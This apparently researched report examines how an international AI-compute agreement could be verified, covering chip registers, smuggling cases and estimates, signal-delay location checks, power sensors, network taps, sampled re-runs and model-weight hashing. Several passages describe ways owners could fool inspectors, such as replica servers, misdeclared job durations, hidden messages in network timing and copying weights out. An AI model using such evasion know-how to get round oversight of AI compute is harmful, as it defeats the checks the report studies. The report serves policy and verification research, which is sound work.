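After the opening count, the inspectorate has to record each change. The table shows what it would need to know at each stage and how an owner could cheat.

| Stage | What the account records | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Wafers used, processors that passed testing, serial numbers | The plant passes off working chips as scrap |
| Sale | Buyer, destination, number and type of chips | The buyer is a front for somebody else |
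| Registration | Owner, site and serial numbers | The owner leaves some chips out |
| Site count | Chips that inspectors found | The owner shows them replicas |
| Resale or transfer | New owner, new site and date | Chips disappear on the way |
| Destruction | Serial numbers of destroyed chips | The owner destroys a dead chip under a working chip's number |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has rules for most of these stages. Within 120 days, each government would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips from a registered cluster would need approval and would have to give 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen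 its destruction.

The draft leaves smaller holdings unregistered. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. But 63 small owners with 16 chips each would have 1,008 between them. If somebody quietly bought them all and put them in one building, the register wouldn't reveal it, because those chips were never listed. Scher and colleagues ask governments to make "reasonable efforts" to notice such purchases. They considered registering every chip but expect few to remain unregistered once the large clusters are listed.

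Today's records fall well short of this. Some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia, others from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through a few big distributors and a great many small resellers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, can see from export filings what a foreign buyer has received over the years, but not what the buyer still has. Only one class of approved foreign data centers has to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

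The customer name on a sales record can also be misleading. TSMC came under investigation over its role in making chips for Huawei, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). An honest production total would have included those chips but listed them under the wrong customer.

### Sampling a data center

Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips at a site instead of every one. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 registered chips are missing, 299 random checks have a 95 percent chance of detecting that some are gone, according to the sampling formula used for missiles and nuclear material. If only 10 are missing, the same chance requires about 26,000 checks. If each check takes one person five minutes, a team of ten could do 299 checks in two and a half hours but would need 27 eight-hour days for 26,000.

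Ten missing chips hardly matter on their own. At the speeds used earlier for hidden data centers, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, while ten would need about eight years. But an owner could take ten chips from each of 100 such sites and have 1,000. Checking 299 chips at one of these sites would have only a 3 percent chance of revealing the loss. Doing so at all 100 would bring the chance of at least one discovery back to 95 percent, but would take nearly 30,000 checks. The inspectorate therefore has to base its sample size on how many missing chips would matter to the whole agreement, even if the loss at each site looks small.

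Owners may also try to fool inspectors with replicas. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with sending Nvidia servers to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replica servers for inspections. Surveillance video shows someone using a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off server boxes, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly attended an inspection posing as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors who only read the stickers would have missed the replicas, however many servers they sampled.

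Avellar and Grunewald recommend verifying the credentials of the company's representatives against those submitted in advance, looking for tampered labels and checking that the equipment runs. They also propose asking an owner, at short notice, to send back specific, randomly chosen chips, which an owner who had sold them could not do. They rate this method as highly effective, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

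### Missing chips and the people who look for them

The Super Micro case also shows how chip accounts and satellite images could support each other. According to Engadget, the servers went on paper to OBON, a company in Bangkok, and US officials said that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 MW of data center space needed to run them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the purchase at roughly 80,000 chips, about half of them B200s. At 1.3 to 2.2 kW per chip, they would have needed 104 to 176 MW. A new data center that size is easy to spot in satellite images, so images showing no such building in Thailand would have been a strong warning. Nvidia rejects the criticism and says that a startup's plans for growth in a friendly country are not a red flag.

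Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia had "counted every one", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. No independent inspectorate exists that could recount the chips. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

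Huang has also argued that AI servers are too big to smuggle. Some are the size of a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds. But in August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged nine people over a scheme that allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers to get 74 servers into China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* values the servers at about $40 million and counts roughly six smuggling cases brought in the United States. In the most recent large case, the US Justice Department announced on 1 October the arrest of Greg Lui, a computer dealer accused of shipping servers worth more than $300 million to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against mixing up the figures in these cases. In the Super Micro case, for example, the buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors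 specify diversions of about $510 million. The charges in that case and against Lui remain unproven.

BIS has few officers to make checks abroad. In 2023 it had about ten posted overseas, and only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. CNAS reported in 2025 that the agency's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. Local sales staff at Nvidia and Super Micro often do the inspections, according to GZERO Media, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, each side's inspectors worked for the government that wanted to find violations.

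### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips smugglers took into China by the end of 2025. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which describe about 157,000 missing or diverted chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI discounted these for doubtful allegations, then scaled them up for undiscovered cases. Its best guess was that about a quarter of the smuggling had been discovered, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Without the discount, the total would be equivalent to about 350,000 H100s at 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year.

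CNAS used the seller method for 2024. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended that estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
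| Epoch AI, from known diversions | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its seller method and some of the numbers it uses from CNAS. The diversion estimate is better evidence because it starts from named cases, though its total depends heavily on the guess about undiscovered cases.

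The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 GW of restricted hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* divides this by the power of the chips alone to get 1.5 to 2.1 million chips. If the 1.5 GW also covers the rest of the servers and the network, the total is about 680,000 to 1.15 million chips. SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips, so outsiders can't tell which conversion is right.

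Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that recent court cases involve less than half a percent of controlled products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Nvidia counts only chips in court cases. The amount smuggled matters more to an arms control agreement than the share, because a single owner of all the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents could match the largest known training run of 2025 in about three weeks.

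Customs records can help check for smuggling without relying on informants or sellers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

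Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so these smugglers had to deceive only the exporting side. They might lose that advantage if Beijing signed an agreement to register chips, because its own police could then pursue unregistered ones. But if the Chinese government itself wanted a secret stock of chips, it could use the same front companies and replica servers, and the people involved would face much less risk of arrest.

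### Locating a chip by signal delay

Chips can also help to report where they are. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets its answer after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 600 km and cannot be on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is about 2,000 km away.

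The owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, so a quick answer proves that the chip is close. A slow answer proves very little, because the signal may also have taken an indirect route or met heavy network traffic, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Using several landmarks helps narrow down the location, because each response time sets a maximum distance from that landmark and the chip has to be within all of them.

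Scher and Thiergart describe the method as relatively imprecise. Each extra millisecond of delay, whether from the network or from the chip's own calculations, widens the circle by 150 km. The method can still show that a chip in Malaysia has not moved to China, but it is barely precise enough for a chip in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, because the answer would have to arrive in less than a millisecond. Distinguishing a declared data center from a secret one 30 km away would require a landmark inside the declared site and answers within a fifth of a millisecond.

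The method is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. But a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond, and a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine respond in its place. Avellar and Grunewald would use signal delay as a first check and send inspectors when a chip stops responding or gives odd results.

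Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which collects data from software on the customer's servers. It can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from Nvidia's two newest generations, but not of H100s. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate location from network delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is probably less than 1 percent of the tens of millions that Nvidia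 says are in service.

### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require something similar. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) allows chips to be tracked through inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips.

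The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100s and complains that the industry wants proof on a global scale before it will allow any deployment. The tracking is physically feasible, but a prototype does not show how well the system would resist a well-funded smuggler.

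According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so companies might be able to comply without signal-delay checks.

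China has treated such proposals as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had a "backdoor", and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that any of its chips had one. Beijing's suspicion is understandable when an American company runs the tracking software and shares the results with American officials. Under an agreement between the two countries, both would need to be able to examine the software and run landmarks, and Huawei's chips would need the same functions as Nvidia's.

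### Registration and surveillance

Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China jointly restrict AI, goes further than the Chip Security Act. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and admit inspectors. A buyer would need permission to resell chips, and data centers that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government disable them. Some readers objected that the plan amounted to a global surveillance state.

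Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall similarly. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and pass inspections, and each sale to a patient is recorded in a database. This annoys doctors and patients, but few people would call it tyranny. Chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories, owned by bigger companies. Phones and laptops would be exempt because, by Plan A's estimate, training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply. If production of these devices approached twice today's level, governments might have to tax them or change their design.

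The reply is convincing about factories and large cloud companies, which already keep most of the necessary records, but weaker for small owners. Enforcing a limit of 16 H100s, as Scher and colleagues propose, could mean inspecting universities, hospitals and small firms that have nothing to hide. The comparison with medicines also shows that records don't always lead to action. American wholesalers had to report their shipments of opioid painkillers to the government, yet over two years they sent nearly nine million pills to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. Like OBON's purchases, the shipments were on record, but nobody stopped them in time.

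Plan A's off switch has no equivalent in drug regulation, where an inspector can close a pharmacy but cannot disable pills that patients already have at home. A foreign government that could halt a country's AI chips could also halt any hospital, bank or army that depended on them. Registering chips requires a state to reveal what it owns, roughly as the INF and New START treaties did for missiles, but neither treaty let one side disable the other's missiles.

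## What inspectors could learn about how a data center is used

A complete chip register would show where a country's chips are but not what they are being used for. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without anyone moving a server. To detect the switch, inspectors need evidence about the workload, and most of the tools for collecting it are prototypes or designs.

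### What a visit can establish

Inspectors walking through a data center can count the servers, check that they are genuine, see whether they are switched on and trace the cables between racks. Training one large model normally takes fast links across the whole cluster, while serving users takes less wiring. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya expects self-contained groups of a few hundred chips to be enough for serving users. A hall with fast links throughout could be used for either purpose. One with fast links only inside such groups would be a poor place to train a large model, though this limit matters less as developers learn to train over slower connections.

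Inspectors could ask the operator for a list of running jobs, but the operator's own software produces that list, so a violator could falsify it.

### Confirming a shutdown

A complete shutdown is the easiest condition to confirm. Inspectors can open the circuit breakers that feed the server racks, seal them, and leave meters on the power supply. Inspectors don't have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing, because any computing is a violation. Similarly, the INF Treaty was easier to verify because any missile of a banned type was illegal. Thermal satellite images could help detect activity between visits.

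The seals have to be on the racks, not just on the main supply. A closed 100 MW data center might still use 1 MW for lighting, security and ventilation. That 1 MW could run about 770 H100s at 1.3 kW each, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks.

David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers altogether and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed closed. This would also stop all the permitted work. Better instruments would allow the data centers to reopen. The author claims no expertise, but the engineers who build the instruments also describe them as unfinished.

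### Power sensors

A power sensor records how much electricity a server or rack uses from moment to moment. The owner declares every job the chips have run. Inspectors estimate how much power those jobs should have taken and compare the total with the readings. If the site used more, some chip time is unaccounted for.

This is material accounting, like the IAEA's for plutonium, and it has the same weakness, which is that a small percentage error at a large site can hide a large amount. Lucid Computing, a startup, is building a test system for such instruments, and its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of no more than 10 percent error when converting an H100's power use into computing work. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Errors in the same direction on every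 server would add up this way, while random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of servers.

The owner can also exaggerate how long the declared work took. Suppose a permitted training job takes 100,000 H100s 75 days at 40 percent utilization. The owner declares that the job ran at 30 percent and took 100 days, and uses the extra 25 days for secret work. The chips were busy throughout, so the power readings may look normal. The secret work would total about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. Baker and colleagues therefore want a way to calculate the highest efficiency a given job could reach and what its power use should look like. They list this as an unsolved research problem, along with server enclosures that reveal tampering.

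Power readings may also give some idea of the type of work the chips are doing. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's model Claude processed records of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature. Claude estimated whether the chips were training a model or running one, and how large the model was. An owner who knew how the software identified the work could try to imitate permitted work, for instance by adding useless calculations to smooth out the power use.

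### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. In a data center, the verifier could put a tap on every cable between the chips and the outside world, and guards would make sure that there was no other connection. Cankaya's design works as follows:

1. A splitter, made of two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light in the cable to the tap.
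2. The tap computes a hash for each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A second splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends. The owner recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The owner keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

The verifier can't read the data from the hashes, but the owner can no longer change the record, because altered data would produce a different hash. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the owner to provide the data it was computed from.

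An owner could still hide messages in details that the hashes do not cover, such as the exact timing of the data or the spare fields in its address labels. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, published by Oxford's AI governance researchers) proposes a gateway that evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send hidden messages, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The paper presents only a design, but estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

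Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's outside connections would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01 percent of the data center's, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Their main weakness is that they do not directly detect a secret training run, though they make it harder to get the trained model out. Taps on the links between chips would record the training itself, but those links carry far more data, so the taps would probably have to record random samples. Cankaya estimates that they would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center, or $20 million to $150 million for the same site. Engineers still have to show that simple glass splitters work at the speeds these links use.

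Data can also leave a building without a network cable, for example by radio or as a faint signal on the power lines. Cankaya believes that shielding, filters and jamming could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, which is too slow to send out a large model's weights in any useful time.

### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can check the work behind the hashes by having some of it rerun. To check answers to users, the verifier picks hashes, and the owner supplies the question, answer and model behind each one. Computers in a sealed room inside the data center confirm that the data match the hash, then run the same model on the same question and compare the answers. To check training, they can start from a saved version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the next saved version. Only a short result leaves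 the room, such as "match" or a list of the hashes that failed.

The two sides don't trust each other's computers, so Cankaya would put at least three sets in the room, with one from the owner's side, one from the verifier's and one from a third party. Every set would get the same data, and nothing would leave the room unless their results agreed. A verifier may also have to use fast AI chips that it did not make and does not trust. It can give these chips the calculation to run but withhold the owner's claimed answer, so that a rigged chip couldn't copy the answer and could pass the check only by doing the calculation.

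Inspectors need to re-run very little of the work, because the sampling formula used for missiles and chips also applies here. The table shows what a run of successful checks would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, at a site with 100,000 H100s. The last two columns assume that false records account for the same share of chip time as they do of all records.

| Checks, all successful | Largest share of false records still plausible | Equivalent number of H100s | Time for them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
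|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 300 | 1 percent | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 300 | 3 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 100 | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 30 | 2.6 years |

Inspectors would have to choose samples by chip time rather than by number of records. Otherwise, an owner could hide a week-long training job in one false record among millions of accurate records of short chats.

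Rerunning a computation may not give exactly the same result, even if the owner reported it honestly. Chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya argues that computers can reproduce the result exactly if the owner records the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed at once. So far he has shown this with a small open model. Other researchers accept small differences and use statistical tests to check whether the differences are too large to come from rounding.

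Hardware faults could also cause false alarms. If one check in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason, a verifier making 11,000 checks a day would get about one unexplained mismatch daily. An owner caught cheating could blame a fault, but if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to measure normal error rates beforehand and agree on steps for investigating a mismatch, but he leaves others to design the procedure.

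Re-running can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. A memory wipe could supplement it. The verifier fills a machine's entire memory with random data, then demands randomly chosen pieces back within a tight deadline. A machine that had kept a secret model would not have room for all the random data. Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, has tried this on Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a server unit with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow, or 43 minutes without the disks. A weekly wipe would therefore take up about 14 percent of the unit's working time with the disks and 0.4 percent without them.

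### Security features in the chips

Inspectors could also get evidence from the chips themselves. Many chips already check at start-up that their software carries a valid signature, a feature called secure boot. Recent Nvidia chips also offer confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data encrypted while the chip works on them. The chip can use a secret key to sign a statement listing the software it has loaded. With further development, it could keep a signed log of its work, which inspectors could check against the owner's declaration. Baker and colleagues believe that this could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method.

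However, a verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Chinese inspectors might not believe a statement signed by an Nvidia chip, and Americans might not believe one signed by a Huawei chip. Close examination may not reveal tampering. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He also notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

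Cankaya therefore wants researchers to give up on AI chips that two rivals both trust and concentrate on taps and duplicate computers that can be added to existing data centers within months. Baker and colleagues count features built into chips as one of several options, but warn that owners might have to replace insecure chips. For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya's case is stronger, because tens of millions of chips are already in use and their makers did not design them for this purpose.

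### Six layers

These instruments make up three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification: features built into chips; network taps; and power meters and similar sensors, combined with re-running declared work. The other three (whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence) depend on people. Once fully developed, each layer should verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. Satellite images are only a supplement because they cannot show what a known data center has computed.

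The layers that depend on people could start soon because they need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. Staff may be too loyal to report a violation, or may lie well enough to get through an interview, and third parties may be unable to check what intelligence agencies report. Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their assessment is based on existing studies, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

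The technical layers seem less independent than the paper suggests when it calls all six layers largely independent. Taps and power sensors both need guards to stop tampering and a trusted set of computers to analyze what they record. An owner who bribed the guards or corrupted those computers could weaken two layers at once. The human layers are better protection against this because an engineer who has seen a secret training run can report it whatever the instruments show.

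### What access gives away

An inspector who can establish what a data center computes may learn much else about it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this as the main reason arms control is rare. A state wants enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if some amount of access is enough for one side and tolerable for the other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the War on the Rocks essay that calls for "filterability", summarizes their argument and applies it to AI. Daley notes that the problem is worst where satellites and other outside methods are not enough and where permitted and forbidden work share a building, and both are true of a large data center.

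Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check a run, inspectors might ask about chip counts, wiring, network traffic and the work itself. The answers could show which sites work for the military and how a laboratory organizes its training. A long series of even brief reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The owner also has to worry about what better software might extract from the same reports in ten years.

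He expects these fears to reinforce each other. A state worried about spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make this worse, since software that is better at finding violations is also better at finding secrets.

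Daley proposes requiring evidence that can be separated from the secrets around it. The parties would specify what each instrument may reveal beyond whether the inspected state is complying. They would test how much leaks when a verifier asks many questions and combines the answers with other information. They would also limit how long anyone keeps the data and give the inspected state records it can audit. Daley says this would slow the cycle but not end it, because some leakage is unavoidable and no safeguard can control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

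### Checks that keep the data private

The taps and sealed rooms are meant to meet this requirement. The owner's data stay in the building, the verifier gets hashes and short results, and the owner sees everything that leaves. Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which ordinary data centers have monitoring devices and the private calculations run in a separate data center verified by both sides.

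Cankaya points to two precedents in nuclear arms control, CIVET and TRIS, which analyze radiation readings from a warhead and show inspectors only a simple verdict. But those systems compare a few measurements on simple hardware. A sealed room for AI would have to run large models, accept new software and handle the owner's weights on computers that the verifier controls. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits from the room could matter. He hopes to fit its computers into as few as three server racks, so that both sides can guard them closely.

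Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for such a room. They let an owner prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers in it. The owner could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret and off the verifier's computers.

The drawback is that proofs take far more computing than the work they verify. In one experiment, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Without the proof, the pass takes less than a second. Proving only a sample of the requests reduces the computing needed. At the speed in the experiment, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.03 percent of the declared requests were false.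 Those 100 chips would be one in 2,000 at the site in Cankaya's example, which has 200,000. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

That estimate is extrapolated from small models. Most such systems also require the owner to reveal the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers), which developers often keep secret. These systems calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so a proof may not match the chip's output exactly. Like re-running, the proofs cover only declared work, so the owner would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

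Privacy-preserving checks are therefore a good reply, at least in principle, to Coe and Vaynman on weights and customer data, but they do less to address the patterns that worry Daley. Under Cankaya's scheme, for example, a busy data center would produce more hashes than an idle one, so the verifier could track how busy it was unless the tap added dummy hashes.

### Pilots in 2026

No published pilot is close to the size of the sites an agreement would cover. Amodo is building a small one on a single rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot is meant to check claims such as "these chips only answer users and do not train" by combining network taps with re-running computations. Amodo is also working on power analysis and memory wipes.

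Lucid's test system has 16 H100s in two servers at a government-funded research institute in Europe. It will check where the chips are, whether their work matches the declared jobs and which model they have loaded. The institute's own team will attack the system without showing Lucid its plans in advance. They will try to swap the chips that store start-up software, fake power readings, forge the signed statements and send data out by hidden routes. Lucid has promised to publish the results, including failures.

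Hardly anyone has tried to defeat such systems. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the basic algorithms had advanced well, but that work on securing the computers that re-run samples, installing taps safely and guarding the site was not on track. It also found that nobody had begun attacking a re-running system. Lucid expects its project to take 18 months and says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. It describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips as an unsolved problem.

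The field is small (Perrigo 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*). Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, counted about 15 full-time engineers worldwide in August 2026. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, he estimates that less than £15 million had been spent on verification technology for international agreements. He is asking the British government to invest in the field and admits that his company would benefit, but the pilots are small, which is consistent with a low figure.

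Demand for these instruments is growing. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. In December, companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those auditors could become early users of some of these instruments, but they would offer China little reassurance because American companies would choose and pay them.

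Milton proposes international experiments in 2027 in which governments would work together to try to defeat the instruments, as American and Soviet scientists once tested methods for measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Britain could also start alone, as it did around 1990, when it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

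## Whether model weights can be verified

Inspectors with network taps and sealed rooms might establish which model a monitored data center is running. They would learn nothing about a copy of that model somewhere else. A trained model is a file, and its size is

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters are the model's weights, and developers usually store each one in two bytes, one byte or half a byte. Using fewer bytes makes the file smaller and the model slightly less accurate. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about 1 TB, which fits on one portable drive. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, which is ordinary in a data center, copying it takes

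1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 840 seconds

or 14 minutes.

Remote sensing cannot detect model weights. American inspectors could tell Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons they emitted, but weights and code give no external sign of what they are, as Help Net Security points out. A drive that contains a model looks the same as an empty one, even under an X-ray. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, so nothing goes missing from the site. The copy can cross a border over the internet, among other traffic, without anyone carrying it.

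An inspector can confirm within minutes that a file is the declared model, but cannot rule out the existence of other copies. Proving that the model gave a particular answer is possible but takes a lot of computation.

### Identifying a file by its hash

An inspector who receives a file can compare its hash with the one the owner published when declaring the model. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. A match therefore makes it practically certain that the file is the declared model.

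A mismatch between hashes proves much less than a match. If the owner changes one parameter out of a trillion by the smallest possible amount, the model behaves as before but its hash is completely different. A list of banned hashes would therefore catch only careless violators. An inspector with the original file could compare the two files number by number and see that almost all the numbers match, but few owners would give a rival the original. Hashes work best when the owner wants the model to be recognized, for example at a data center that may run only approved models.

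The inspector also has to know that the chips are using the file the owner presented. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each chip could occasionally record a hash of the part of the model in its memory and sign it with a secret key. They expect this to take one to five years to develop. It would work best with chips that both sides trust, but Cankaya considers such chips out of reach for now. A perfect match would identify the model but wouldn't show how it was trained or what it can do.

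### Proving which model gave an answer

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a program that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The provider first converts the model to a version that calculates only with whole numbers, so that the same input always gives the same output. It then publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. For each request, the program proves that the reply follows from the prompt and the committed weights, without revealing the weights. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

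Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
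| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
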